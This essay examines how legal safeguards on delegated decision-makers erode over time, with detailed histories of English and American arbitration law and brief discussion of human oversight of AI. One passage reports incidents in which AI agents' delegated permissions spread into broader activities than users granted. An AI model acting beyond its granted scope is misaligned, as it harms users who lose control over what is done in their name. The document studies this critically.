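# What happens to the safeguards on delegated decision-makers once the law accepts them

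## How a safeguard on a delegated decision can be lost

In law, a delegated decision-maker is a person, body or machine that decides a matter in place of the usual authority. For example, a court may leave a contract dispute to a private arbitrator, a legislature may leave an agency to set the permitted level of a pollutant, or a lender may use a formula to decide who gets a loan.

People usually delegate a decision because the delegate is cheaper, quicker or more knowledgeable, but a delegate that knows more is also harder to check. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes administrative law as governing agencies that have more expertise than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and that may depart from their original goals. Legislators and judges who accept a new delegate therefore tend to attach conditions, such as requiring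 the parties to agree to it or allowing a court to review the result. An original safeguard is a condition that dates from when the law first accepted the delegation.

The evidence of what happens to these safeguards over time comes from nine cases of delegation: arbitration in England, arbitration in the United States, American administrative agencies, American magistrate judges, credit scoring, automated decisions about individuals in Europe, aircraft autopilots, driverless cars, and computer evidence in English criminal courts.

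### An everyday case: the lasting power of attorney

In England and Wales, an adult (the "donor") can sign a lasting power of attorney appointing one or more "attorneys", who may be relatives, friends or solicitors, to make decisions on the donor's behalf, especially if illness or an accident leaves the donor unable to make them. The British government's guide, *Make, register or end a lasting power of attorney*, lists the conditions. A "certificate provider", who cannot be one of the attorneys, must confirm that the donor is acting by choice and understands the document. Health and money are covered by separate forms, so a donor can delegate financial decisions without delegating medical ones. The attorneys cannot act until the Office of the Public Guardian has registered the document, and people listed by the donor have three weeks to raise concerns. The donor can end the arrangement by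 a deed of revocation. The Court of Protection can remove an attorney, and the power ends when the donor dies.

The law is this cautious because an attorney can sell the donor's house, and the donor may be unable to notice.

Donors can revoke a power of attorney only while they have mental capacity, and an attorney for health and welfare can act only once the donor has lost it. For health decisions, the donor therefore loses the ability to revoke at about the time the attorney's power begins. The right to revoke remains in the rules, but the donor now depends on somebody else to complain and on a court to act.

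### The kinds of safeguard

Consent means that the delegate has no power over people who have not agreed to it. Revocability is the power to withdraw a matter before the delegate decides it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on software agents that act through their users' online accounts, includes revocability in its definition of delegation because without it the arrangement starts to look like a transfer of the account. The same reasoning applies to older delegates, since a person who agreed once and can never take the matter back has given it away.

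Limits of scope confine the delegate to certain matters, sums or people. An expiry date ends the delegation unless somebody renews it, so supporters have to act to keep the arrangement instead of critics having to act to end it.

A duty to give reasons corrects no errors by itself, but without reasons people can hardly tell whether a decision is worth challenging. A challenge leads to a review, and reviews vary greatly in strength. In review on the merits, a second decision-maker asks whether the first decision was right and properly reached. The strongest version is de novo review, in which the reviewer decides the question afresh and gives the first decision no weight. A reviewer who practises deference accepts the delegate's answer if it is reasonable, even if they would have answered differently. Judicial review in England is narrower in another way. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's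 *Judicial review* describes it as a challenge to how a public body made its decision, "rather than the rights and wrongs of the conclusion reached". A public body that loses may be free to make the same decision again, if it does so lawfully.

Human override, the power of a person to stop or reverse a machine, can also be weak in practice. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that a person who quickly approves whatever the machine proposes has no real control, and asks whether that person has the time, information and incentives to contest the output. Meaningful human involvement is the stronger standard, because it requires someone with the authority, information and time to change the decision to take part in it.

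### Five routes of loss, and substitution

Repeal is the easiest route to see. A legislature strikes the condition out, and there is a bill and a date.

Waiver means giving up a safeguard by agreement, often by signing a standard form or failing to object. The safeguard stays in the statute and still applies to everyone who has not waived it. Because each waiver is a private act, a historian may find no single year in which the safeguard was lost.

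Courts and agencies can also weaken a condition by interpreting it narrowly. Suppose a statute requires "a human decision" and a court holds that an official who clicks "approve" on a screen of two hundred names has made a decision about each one. The statute's wording is unchanged, but the official no longer has to consider each case individually.

In extension, a delegation spreads to people or uses that its condition never covered, while the condition still applies to the people it originally covered. Writers on data protection call a related idea function creep, which *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Something similar happens with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents and finds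 44 in which permissions or decisions that users had delegated for one purpose spread into broader activities. The delegation stayed available after its original conditions had changed, and nobody renewed or narrowed it. A collection of incidents can show that this happens, but hardly how often.

Hollowing is the hardest to detect. The safeguard stays in the law but stops changing outcomes, because people do not use it, nobody funds it, or officials perform it as a formality. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes one form, a shift "from judgment to ratification". A human still signs the final decision, but a system upstream shapes the record and the options that person sees. Habit alone can hollow out a safeguard. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) refers to a "zone of indifference" within which people accept decisions without further scrutiny, and proposes adding deliberate friction to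 the overseer's task. Hollowing can also begin inside an organisation, without an outside cause such as a budget cut. Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek, in *How Institutions Decay*, look for internal causes, such as hospital staff losing their motivation to give good care.

Substitution differs from all five because lawmakers replace one safeguard with another, and the people affected may end up as well protected as before, or better. That depends on whether the new safeguard covers the same people, whether it guards against the same kind of error, and whether anyone uses it. Replacing a hearing with a published complaints procedure that nobody knows about, for example, leaves people less protected.

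### Drift, layering and conversion

Political scientists have studied the same pattern, in which rules stay in place while their effects change, mostly in welfare states. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, looked at how much protection Americans actually had and found that it had shrunk. This challenged earlier research, which had looked at formal rules and found that American social programmes survived the 1980s and 1990s largely intact.

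His main term is drift, a change in a policy's operation or effect without much change in its structure. One of his examples is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, which Congress passed in 1974. A clause that almost nobody noticed exempted self-funded health plans, those that employers finance directly, from state regulation. Employers rushed to set up such plans. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was fairly easy. According to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health-policy research organisation KFF, state laws that make insurers report denied claims still do not apply to private employers' self-funded plans, which cover most insured Americans under 65.

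Hacker also borrows the terms conversion and layering. Conversion, from Kathleen Thelen, means redirecting an existing institution to new purposes. Layering, from Eric Schickler, means adding new institutions on top of old ones that reformers cannot dismantle. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in the *Introduction* to *Beyond Continuity*, complained that scholars tended to understate such change or to classify all of it as minor adjustment. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, adopt Streeck and Thelen's four types of change: drift, conversion, layering and displacement, which means replacing old rules with new ones.

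The terms match the routes of loss only roughly, because the political scientists classify changes by what happens to a rule, not by how a person loses its protection.

| Route | The rule on paper | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Disappears | Displacement, if a new rule follows; Hacker's "revision" also covers plain elimination |
| Waiver | Stays, beside a rule that lets people give it up | Layering, then drift as more people sign |
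| Narrowing by interpretation | Stays, with a smaller meaning | Conversion |
| Extension | Stays, while the delegation grows past it | Drift, or layering where a new statute adds the new group |
| Hollowing | Stays, without effect | Drift; conversion where someone turns the check into a formality on purpose |
| Substitution | Gives way to another safeguard | Displacement |

Both frameworks also include predictions about which kind of change will occur, and these agree only in part. Hacker expects conversion where formal change is hard, the people carrying out the policy have wide discretion and its supporters are weak, because reformers who cannot amend the rule reinterpret it instead. Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where defenders of the rule have few means of blocking change, since whoever can veto a repeal can often veto a hostile reading as well. Where defenders are strong, they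 expect drift or layering. Hacker also counts strong supporters as a barrier to conversion. The accounts differ on a rule that is hard to amend, leaves wide discretion and has no strong coalition behind it, for which Hacker's account predicts conversion and Mahoney and Thelen's predicts drift. On either account, a search confined to repeals would miss much of the loss, especially where the safeguard is popular.

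Interpretation can also add protection. Mahoney and Thelen retell how Congress created the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 and deliberately made it weak. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts' broad readings turned a weak provision into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 1,000 wrong. The people affected challenge 5% of the wrong decisions, which is 50, and half of those challenges succeed. Review therefore corrects 25 errors and leaves 975 uncorrected.

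Now suppose that half of the people affected sign a form waiving review, and that they would otherwise have been as likely as the rest to bring a challenge. The number of challenges falls from 50 to 25, and review corrects about 12 errors. The right to review is unchanged on paper. Challengers still win half the time, so an official who looked only at the success rate would not notice that fewer errors were being corrected.

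The arithmetic is a product of four terms:

corrected errors = wrong decisions × share of people who keep the right × share of those who challenge × share of challenges that succeed

In the example with waiver this is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 12.5. Because the terms multiply, halving any of the three shares halves the number of corrections. If a reviewer became more deferential, so that a quarter of challenges succeeded instead of half, corrections would also fall from 25 to 12.5, without any waiver. Extension affects the first term. If the agency took on another 10,000 decisions with the same error rate and no right of review, it would still correct 25 errors, but out of 2,000 instead of 1,000.

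Challenge rates can be well below 5%. In 2024 insurers selling through HealthCare.gov, the US federal insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and KFF counted 262,982 internal appeals, roughly 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials on appeal, so they reversed only about one in a thousand of all denials this way. Many of the other denials were no doubt correct, though nobody knows how many. But in a 2023 survey only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert.

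The figures are different in Medicare Advantage, the private-insurance branch of the American public scheme for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals to authorise treatment in advance in 2024, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. About nine in every hundred refusals were therefore overturned at least in part. Some of the gap may exist because refusing treatment beforehand is a different act from refusing a bill afterwards. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) describes another possible cause, which is that a refusal upheld by a Medicare Advantage insurer goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that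 this gives insurers a reason to look harder at the first appeal.

If that is right, counting the outside reviewer's reversals understates what outside review achieves, because some of its effect comes earlier. A high reversal rate, as KFF points out, may mean that the first decisions were wrong or only that the first requests lacked documents.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that acceptance itself weakens safeguards. Once a delegate is lawful and familiar, people worry less about the risks that led to the conditions, but complying with them still takes time and money for every decision. The organisations that must comply are few and permanent, while the people the conditions protect are scattered, and many of them deal with the delegate only once. Hacker's work suggests that policies last longer when they benefit organised groups, as American pensions do. Cash assistance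 for the poor had no such group to defend it in 1996. If the claim is right, safeguards that benefit organised groups should outlast the others, whatever the delegate's record.

A rival explanation is earned relaxation, the view that lawmakers loosened the conditions because the delegate proved reliable. Some American insurers run "gold card" programmes, which KFF describes as exempting doctors and other providers from some advance approvals if their requests consistently pass, for instance 90% of the time. These programmes rely on a measured record, but the standard is often vaguer. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one practitioner expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew, and confidence can grow without any measurement. Showing that a relaxation was earned therefore requires evidence of reliability that predates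 the change and that the people making the change relied on. A good record is a reason to relax a safeguard against mistakes, but it has little bearing on one that exists because people are entitled to agree to their judge, or because someone must answer for a death. Another participant in the same study, for example, worked in defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however capable the machine is.

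The other rival explanation is substitution, in which the old safeguard was lost because something else now serves the same purpose. Supporting this explanation requires identifying a replacement that was in force at about the time the old safeguard was lost, and some evidence that the replacement corrects errors. The explanations can also combine, as when a reliable delegate earns part of its freedom and gains the rest through standard forms.

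To separate them, it helps to ask three questions about each of the nine cases: what the condition was when the law first accepted the delegate, what the law says now, and how often the condition changes an outcome. Statutes and judgments usually answer the first two. Evidence on the third is much thinner. Hacker made the same complaint about welfare programmes, where there was hardly any good data on how officials carried out the rules. Early figures are the scarcest, and without them we cannot tell a safeguard that has stopped working from one that never worked.

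## Arbitration in England: from a revocable promise to an appeal that can be waived

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute ask a private person or panel to decide it instead of a court. Lawyers call the decision an award. Medieval English guilds used arbitration to settle quarrels between travelling merchants before they left town, but the King's courts generally did not enforce the agreements. *The Revocability of Contract Provisions Controlling Resolution of Future Disputes* (Carrington and Castle, 2004) treats Vynior's Case (1609) as the first major statement of the common law's position. The court was willing to support arbitration, but either party could back out before the award.

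### Withdrawal at a price

Robert Vynior and William Wilde agreed to arbitrate their disputes, and Wilde gave a bond for £100, which he would forfeit if he did not "stand to and abide" the award. Wilde then cancelled the authority to arbitrate. Vynior sued and won the £100 and a further £20 in damages. Lord Coke, explaining the decision, said that Wilde had still been free to cancel, because nobody can make irrevocable a power that is revocable by its nature.

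Parliament upset this balance in 1697 by barring people from collecting the full sum of a bond unless they had lost that much. Someone whose opponent walked out of an arbitration could still sue in court, so the provable loss was usually small and withdrawing now cost little. The Arbitration Act of 1698 supplied a new deterrent. Parties could have a court adopt their agreement as its own order, and anyone who then withdrew was in contempt. Until the court made the order, however, either party could still withdraw.

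In Kill v Hollister (1746), a judge based the right to withdraw on a different ground, the ouster doctrine. Under this common-law rule, private parties cannot remove the courts' jurisdiction over their disputes by contract. An arbitration clause therefore could not stop a party from suing, whatever its wording.

Lawyers found a way to draft around the doctrine, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, approved it in *Scott v Avery* (1856). The clause barred anyone from suing until arbitrators had settled the amount due. If an insurer promises to pay whatever sum arbitrators fix, it owes nothing until they fix one, so there is no claim for a court to hear and the court has lost no jurisdiction. One of the judges who advised the Lords thought this a mere attempt to evade the law. In *Czarnikow v Roth, Schmidt and Company* (1922), Lord Justice Bankes of the Court of Appeal accepted that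 such a clause was "to a substantial extent" an ouster, though a lawful one. After *Scott v Avery*, a well-drafted clause could make people arbitrate before suing, but it could not bar them from the courts altogether.

### Jealous judges or partial arbitrators

In Scott v Avery, Lord Campbell thought that the courts' resistance to arbitration probably went back to old contests between courts over jurisdiction. On this explanation, judges disliked arbitrators because they saw them as competitors.

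Carrington and Castle think this is a mistake that later judges copied from one another. In their view, the right to withdraw kept arbitrators impartial. A seventeenth-century arbitrator was usually a fellow merchant with no official duty to be fair or to follow the law, and a small trading community could turn against one of its members. The only control on the arbitrator was that either party could dismiss him, so he knew he needed the trust of both. They add that the courts readily enforced awards and agreements to arbitrate existing disputes. Judges who wanted the business for themselves could have declared bonds like Wilde's void, but in Vynior's Case they awarded both the bond and damages.

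This is good evidence against the jealousy explanation, but weaker evidence for the impartiality one. Coke gave no policy reason, so Carrington and Castle had to infer one. They also point out that judges applied the 1698 Act as narrowly as they could, which they attribute to its lack of any provision for a fair hearing, but jealous judges would also have applied it narrowly. The article also advocates restoring the right to withdraw from arbitration clauses in standard-form contracts, and American car dealers had earlier paid Carrington to argue for a bill that restored that right for them.

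*The Changing Role of the High Court* (Meisel, 1984) reports three other motives that the judge Lord Parker suggested for the courts' practice of correcting arbitrators' legal mistakes: jealousy, fear that merchants would develop a separate body of law, and a desire for something in return for helping to enforce awards. Parliament eventually enacted something close to such an exchange.

### The exchange of 1889

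Parliament gradually made it harder to withdraw from arbitration. From 1833, a party whose agreement had become a court order needed the court's permission to withdraw, and the court could compel witnesses to attend the arbitration. From 1854, either party could obtain such an order even if the agreement did not provide for one. The Arbitration Act 1889 then made almost every arbitration agreement irrevocable without the court's permission, unless the agreement said otherwise.

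The same Act let the courts make an arbitrator refer a question of law to them. Carrington and Castle call this "a change of doctrinal guards", and it meets most of the conditions for a substitution. The same statute removed the old safeguard and created the new one, which covered the same people. But the new safeguard guarded against a different kind of error. A merchant had been able to withdraw because he distrusted the arbitrator for any reason, whereas the new power dealt only with mistakes of law. The arbitrator's findings of fact were final, and a merchant whose neighbours had turned against him probably had most to fear from those. He could still ask a court for permission to withdraw, or ask it to set the award aside for misconduct, but he now had to persuade a judge.

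### How an arbitrator "stated a case"

The courts already had one way to correct arbitrators' legal mistakes. Kent v Elstob (1802) confirmed that a court could set aside an award if it showed a mistake of law on its face. Arbitrators learned to hide such mistakes by giving no reasons. The remedy was also crude, since the court could only uphold the award or quash it, and after quashing the arbitration had to start again.

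The "case stated", or "special case", was a way round both problems. Parliament put it into statute in 1854 as something an arbitrator could choose to do, and later gave the courts power to insist. In its developed form it worked like this:

1. Before the award, a party asked the arbitrator to put a question of law to the High Court.
2. If the arbitrator refused, the party could ask the court to order it, and the arbitrator had to allow time for that.
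3. The arbitrator wrote an award that set out the facts and the question, often with one result if the court agreed with his view of the law and another if it did not.
4. The High Court answered the question. The loser could go on to the Court of Appeal and, with permission, to the House of Lords.
5. The winner could enforce the award only once the courts had finished.

Parties had to frame their questions before they knew which facts the arbitrator would find. A judge in 1976 compared this to aiming at a moving object in the dark. *Where the Kings Writ Does Not Run* (Conrick, 2012) recounts how one party in that case largely won before the arbitrator, then lost in the Court of Appeal on the question its own barrister had drafted. In a lighter version of the procedure, the consultative case, the arbitrator asked for the court's opinion partway through and then continued the arbitration.

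Meisel gives an extreme example of how long this could take. In 1912 a company bought 6,000 tonnes of soya beans, and the ship carrying them sank. The arbitrators asked the court what the contract meant, accepted its answer, and then decided the case on a trade custom instead. The buyers challenged the award. The dispute went to the Divisional Court three times, the Court of Appeal twice and the House of Lords once, and in the end the award stood. Lord Justice Scrutton called it "a very expensive cargo of soya beans". Meisel adds that the courts caused part of the trouble, because the House of Lords had to correct earlier Court of Appeal rulings.

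### Sugar, and a safeguard nobody could sign away

In August 1921 the firm of Czarnikow sold about 20,000 cases of Belgian sugar cubes to Roth, Schmidt on the printed form of the Refined Sugar Association. The association's rules sent all disputes to its own council, and rule 19 barred both sides from asking for a special case. The buyers refused 7,574 of the cases of sugar. At the arbitration they asked the council to state a case, or at least to wait while they applied to the court. The council thought rule 19 prevented it from agreeing, and it issued its award two days after the hearing.

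The Court of Appeal held unanimously that this part of rule 19 was void. Lord Justice Bankes said that powerful trade organisations were encouraging, "if not compelling", people to stay away from the courts, and that unlimited power "does not conduce to reasonableness of view or conduct". Atkin feared that each trade would have its own law, since an association could impose its terms on members and on anyone who dealt with them. Lawyers best remember Scrutton's sentence: "There must be no Alsatia in England where the King's writ does not run." Alsatia was a district of London where debtors and criminals had once been safe from arrest.

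The judges had extended the ouster doctrine to a power that Parliament had created only in 1889. Parliament also tightened the rules. Conrick points out that the 1889 Act had let parties exclude one form of the case stated, an award stated as a special case, and that the Arbitration Act 1950 dropped the words that allowed this. After that, parties could not waive any form of the procedure. The courts' control over arbitrators' decisions on law was then at its strongest, almost three and a half centuries after Vynior's Case.

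### Why Parliament abolished the case stated

The procedure became a way of putting off payment. In 1973, in *The Lysland*, the Court of Appeal held that arbitrators should state a case whenever a party raised a point of law that was substantial, clear-cut and necessary to the decision. It reversed a ruling by Mr Justice Kerr, who had also wanted the courts to weigh the arbitrator's experience, the importance of the dispute and the effects of delay. By 1977 he was complaining that special cases "used to be the exception, but they are becoming the rule". Inflation and interest rates were high, and a company that owed £1 million might gain more by keeping the money for a year than it would pay in interest and legal costs.

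The courts had begun to deal with delay themselves. In The Furness Bridge, two weeks before the new Act passed, charterers of a supertanker plainly owed $475,000 and disputed a further $70,000. The Court of Appeal allowed them a special case only if they first paid the $475,000. Such conditions remove the profit from delay but keep the review. The court later said that it would only very rarely make a party pay the whole of a disputed sum into court, so the remedy was limited, but it shows that Parliament had another way to discourage delay.

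Parliament was also worried about losing business. Governments and multinational companies were signing very large contracts for ports, refineries and whole towns, and many did not want an English court involved. Lord Hacking, a lawyer with experience of arbitration in New York, opened a debate in May 1978 and read out a letter from an American company lawyer who had told his staff never to agree to arbitrate in the United Kingdom. Hansard's *International Arbitration London*, the official record of the debate, also shows where the best-known figure in the campaign came from. Lord Cullen of Ashbourne multiplied an estimated 5,000 arbitrations a year in London on such contracts by an average cost of £100,000, which he said he could not vouch for, and guessed that the work was worth £500 million to Britain. He thought that perhaps half of it might go abroad. Conrick, citing *The Economist*,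 gives £500 million as the top estimate of what Britain was losing each year, so a guess at the value of all the work had become an estimate of the loss. Meisel mentions a suggestion that the figure was too high by a factor of 100.

But Christopher Staughton, a leading barrister who later became a judge, observed in 1979 that traders with no connection to England were still choosing London arbitration in tens or even hundreds of thousands of contracts a year. That choice was at least consistent with their liking the special case because it made arbitrators decide according to law.

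Section 1 of the *Arbitration Act 1979* abolished the case stated and the court's power to set aside awards for errors on their face. It replaced them with an appeal to the High Court on a question of law, which needed either the consent of all the parties or the court's permission. The court could order arbitrators to give reasons, and could attach conditions to its permission, such as payment of the disputed sum into court. The Act also allowed parties to waive the right to appeal, but when they could do so depended on the kind of contract.

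| Contract | When the parties could give up the appeal |
|---|---|
| International, outside the three trades below | At any time, including in the original contract |
| Domestic | Only once the arbitration had begun |
| Shipping, insurance and commodities | Only once the arbitration had begun, unless foreign law governed the contract; a minister could lift the restriction |

In a debate in December 1978 (Hansard, 1978), the Lord Chancellor defended the domestic rule as a protection for consumers and small traders, whom a stronger party might bully into giving up the appeal in advance. For the three trades, the senior judge Lord Diplock relied on the same concern about standard forms as the judges in Czarnikow. He said that in several branches of commerce it was impossible to trade except on a trade association's printed terms.

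In Hansard (1979), the Solicitor-General gave the Commons further reasons from the committee behind the bill. The committee had found no widespread wish in these trades to give up court review, and it believed that English commercial law needed a supply of cases to develop. It proposed a trial period of two or three years. Meisel found this position hard to follow because the committee argued both that court review drove construction disputes away and that it kept shipping disputes in London. He suggested that the real reason was perhaps that the Commercial Court would have few cases without these trades, which would lend some support to Lord Campbell's theory of judicial jealousy, at least for 1979.

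The case for the Act rested on delay and lost business. Speakers praised London's arbitrators but did not rely on any measured improvement in how well they applied the law, so the Act is poor evidence for earned relaxation. It fits substitution better, because the new appeal came with reasons and without the automatic delay. But where the parties to an international contract waived the appeal in advance, nothing replaced it.

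### The Nema: narrower than the Act

The 1979 Act said little about when judges should permit an appeal. The question of law had to be one that could substantially affect a party's rights, and Gross (2018), a Court of Appeal judge, notes that there were no other rules on how to handle applications. Keating Chambers' *A Brief History of The Arbitration Act 1996* (2022) says that the appeal was apparently meant for only the rarest cases, but that the Act did not make this clear. Mr Justice Goff, who had sat on the committee behind the bill, could find nothing in the Act to suggest that courts should allow some questions of law and refuse others.

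The House of Lords settled the matter in 1981 in The Nema, a dispute over whether events had ended a ship's charter. Lord Diplock, giving the leading judgment, said that if the dispute concerned a clause written for one contract, a judge should give permission to appeal only if the arbitrator was obviously wrong from reading the award alone, without hearing argument. If it concerned a standard clause, the applicant needed a strong initial case that the arbitrator was wrong, and the answer had to make commercial law significantly clearer. Diplock inferred these tests from the general direction of the Act, which had abolished the old forms of review and allowed parties to exclude the new one.

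Two years earlier he had described a looser test, telling the Lords in the February debate in Hansard (1979) that a court would want "a good arguable case" that the arbitrator had gone wrong in law. A case can be arguable without the arbitrator being obviously wrong, so some appeals that Parliament might have expected to go ahead would now fail at the first step. This is a clear example of loss by narrow interpretation. The committee that prepared the next Act said that the judges had limited the appeal in a way "which was not evident from the words of the Act themselves". Noussia, Al Muqaimi and Nedeva, in *How to Teach an Old Dog New Tricks*, quote that remark and explain that Parliament then wrote many of the judges' limits into the statute.

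### Section 69 and the defence of finality

Section 69 of the Arbitration Act 1996 still governs appeals on points of law. Unless all the parties agree to the appeal, a judge must be satisfied of four things:

- the question will substantially affect the rights of a party;
- it is a question that the arbitrators were asked to decide;
- on the facts they found, their answer is obviously wrong, or the question is of general public importance and their answer is at least open to serious doubt;
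- it is just and proper for a court to step in although the parties chose arbitration.

The parties can also agree that there will be no appeal, and section 69 has no separate rule for contracts on standard forms. Their agreement need not mention appeals. Agreeing that the arbitrators will give no reasons excludes an appeal, and so does adopting the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration, which contain a waiver. The Refined Sugar Association could now use its rules to keep questions of law out of the courts, which the Court of Appeal stopped it from doing in 1922.

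People who defend this arrangement argue that the parties chose arbitration because it is quick and private and lets them pick someone who knows their trade, and that an appeal undoes much of that. Diplock accepted in 1978 that some parties want a final answer above all and will risk some mistakes of law to get it. The argument is strong for a contract that two well-advised companies have negotiated line by line. It is weaker for a printed form, because the parties may never have considered whether to give up an appeal. It also leaves out later traders, who get no guidance from a dispute that ends in private. Meisel stresses that English commercial law grew to a considerable extent out of appeals from arbitrations.

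Shipping is the main exception. The terms of the London Maritime Arbitrators Association do not exclude appeals, and according to Noussia and colleagues, most of the appeals that courts hear under section 69 are about shipping. Shipowners and charterers reuse the same forms, so a ruling on one clause is useful to many of them. Their right of appeal has survived without special legal protection, which fits the prediction that safeguards last longer where they benefit an organised group.

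The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (2026) records 73 applications to appeal under section 69 during the legal year, up from 53 the year before. By October 2025 judges had refused permission in 21 and granted it in 18. No appeal had yet succeeded. Two had failed, four applicants had discontinued, one case had moved to another court, and 45 were awaiting a decision on permission or a final result. These categories overlap because the court also counts each of the 18 permissions under its later status.

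Judges gave permission in 18 of the 39 applications they had decided, more than the wording of section 69 might suggest. At least 11 of those 18 cases were still open, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of a successful appeal, though the court describes the success rate of challenges to awards in general as low. A decision on permission took 118 days on average. The court counts applications, not arbitrations, so its figures cannot show how many parties had waived the right to appeal before any dispute arose.

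### What changed in 2025

The Law Commission, which recommends reforms of English law, reviewed the 1996 Act and recommended no change to section 69. Noussia and colleagues report that the Commission thought the section struck an appropriate balance between finality and legal oversight. The committee that prepared the Act had similarly kept a limited appeal, reasoning that people who go to arbitration generally expect the arbitrators to apply the law properly. Noussia and colleagues agree that the section is sound in principle, but they find that parties often present questions of fact as questions of law, and that judges grant permission to appeal inconsistently.

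The Arbitration Act 2025, in force since 1 August 2025, cut back a different safeguard. Section 67 of the 1996 Act lets a party argue that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction, for example because that party never agreed to arbitrate. Courts used to decide this de novo, rehearing all the evidence and hearing any new evidence. Now they rehear evidence only if justice requires it, and a party can raise a new objection only if it could not have discovered the point earlier.

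The old rule allowed the losing side to use the arbitration to practise its case before arguing it again in court. But arbitrators have power over a dispute only because the parties gave it to them, and a court uses section 67 to check that they did. A person who never agreed to arbitrate now has more reason to put the whole case to the tribunal whose authority they dispute, because a judge may not later hear anything they left out. Of the 24 challenges to jurisdiction filed in 2023–2024, the last full legal year before the change, three had succeeded by the time of the court's report and five were still pending.

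## Arbitration in the United States: from merchants to employees and consumers

American courts inherited the English rule that either side could back out of arbitration before the award, and Congress set out to end that rule with the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. Section 2 makes a written arbitration clause in a maritime contract, or in a contract involving interstate commerce, "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable." A court can refuse to enforce the clause only on a ground, such as fraud, that would apply to any contract. New York merchants and a committee of the American Bar Association had campaigned for the Act. They wanted quick decisions on questions such as whether goods matched their description, and they were tired of opponents who agreed to arbitrate and then went to court.

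### Small print and the worker exemption

At a Senate hearing in 1923, Senator Thomas Walsh objected that many contracts, such as insurance policies and employment contracts, were "really not voluntary things at all". He said people had to take the terms or leave them, and would give up their right to a court by signing. W. H. H. Piatt, speaking for the bar association's committee, replied that the bill was for merchants and had nothing to do with labour disputes. The seamen's union was not reassured, and Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, suggested an exemption. Section 1 therefore exempts the employment contracts of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce", but Congress wrote no exemption for people who bought insurance.

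The Act also gave the courts no power to correct an arbitrator's mistakes of law. Under section 10, a judge can set aside an award for corruption, fraud, evident partiality or serious procedural misconduct, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. By contrast, when Parliament made English arbitration clauses irrevocable in 1889, it let the courts rule on questions of law in return. The lack of review for legal mistakes may have mattered little to two merchants arguing about the quality of a shipment, but it mattered more once arbitrators began to decide claims under statutes that protect the weaker party.

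### Arbitrators take on statutory claims

For about sixty years the Supreme Court mostly kept such claims in court. In Wilko v. Swan (1953), a customer accused a brokerage firm of misleading him about a stock and sued under the Securities Act of 1933, which voids any agreement to waive its protections. The firm relied on the arbitration clause in his account agreement. The Court held that the clause was a forbidden waiver because an arbitrator would have to apply the Act without a judge's instruction, might give no reasons, and could misread the law with no court able to correct him.

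The states could also protect people from arbitration clauses until Southland v. Keating (1984). 7-Eleven franchisees had sued under a California franchise law that, as California's highest court read it, guaranteed them a hearing in court. Chief Justice Burger held that the federal Act also applied in state courts and overrode the California law, since otherwise a party could escape an arbitration clause by choosing a state court. Justice O'Connor dissented, arguing that the Congress of 1925 had regarded the Act as a rule of procedure for federal courts only. After Southland, a state legislature that wanted to protect consumers or workers from arbitration needed Congress's permission.

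A year later, in Mitsubishi Motors v. Soler Chrysler-Plymouth, the Court sent a Puerto Rican car dealer's antitrust claims to arbitrators in Japan. It reasoned that a party who agrees to arbitrate a statutory claim keeps all the rights in the statute and only changes who decides. It also said that a clause taking away the statutory rights themselves would be invalid, and that American courts would review the award when asked to enforce it. The courts would check only that the arbitrators had considered and decided the antitrust claims, not whether they had decided them correctly.

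The Court overruled Wilko by five votes to four in Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express (1989), attributing the older decision to an outdated hostility to arbitration. It had moved in this direction two years earlier in Shearson/American Express v. McMahon, where it observed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, had gained wide powers since 1953 over the securities industry's arbitration rules. This is the best evidence for substitution in the American cases, because a public body now supervised the arbitrators' procedures and its supervision covered the same investors.

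In Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane (1991), the Court extended the reasoning to employment. Robert Gilmer, a financial manager, had lost his job at 62 and sued for age discrimination, but his registration with the New York Stock Exchange required arbitration. He objected that the parties had unequal bargaining power and that review of arbitrators' decisions was weak. The majority replied that unequal bargaining power was no reason to treat all such agreements as unenforceable, and that limited review was enough to make arbitrators follow the statute. It also relied on the Exchange's rules, which provided for written awards and some exchange of evidence. Most employers who later adopted arbitration had no such regulator setting their rules. Some used the Due Process Protocol, a set of fairness standards that arbitration bodies, unions and lawyers' groups agreed on in 1995, but no law required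 them to.

The decisions are weak evidence that courts relaxed the safeguards because arbitrators had proved reliable. In Mitsubishi, the Court said the time for doubting arbitrators' competence had passed, but it did not base this on any measurement of how accurately they applied statutes.

### The exemption shrinks to transport workers

Gilmer's arbitration agreement was with the Exchange, not his employer, so the Court could leave open what section 1 meant. It decided the question in Circuit City v. Adams (2001). Saint Clair Adams had applied for a job at an electronics shop on a form that required any employment dispute to go to arbitration, and he later sued for discrimination. The Court held, by five votes to four, that section 1 exempts only transport workers. Justice Kennedy reasoned that general words at the end of a list take their meaning from the items before them, which here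 were seamen and railroad employees.

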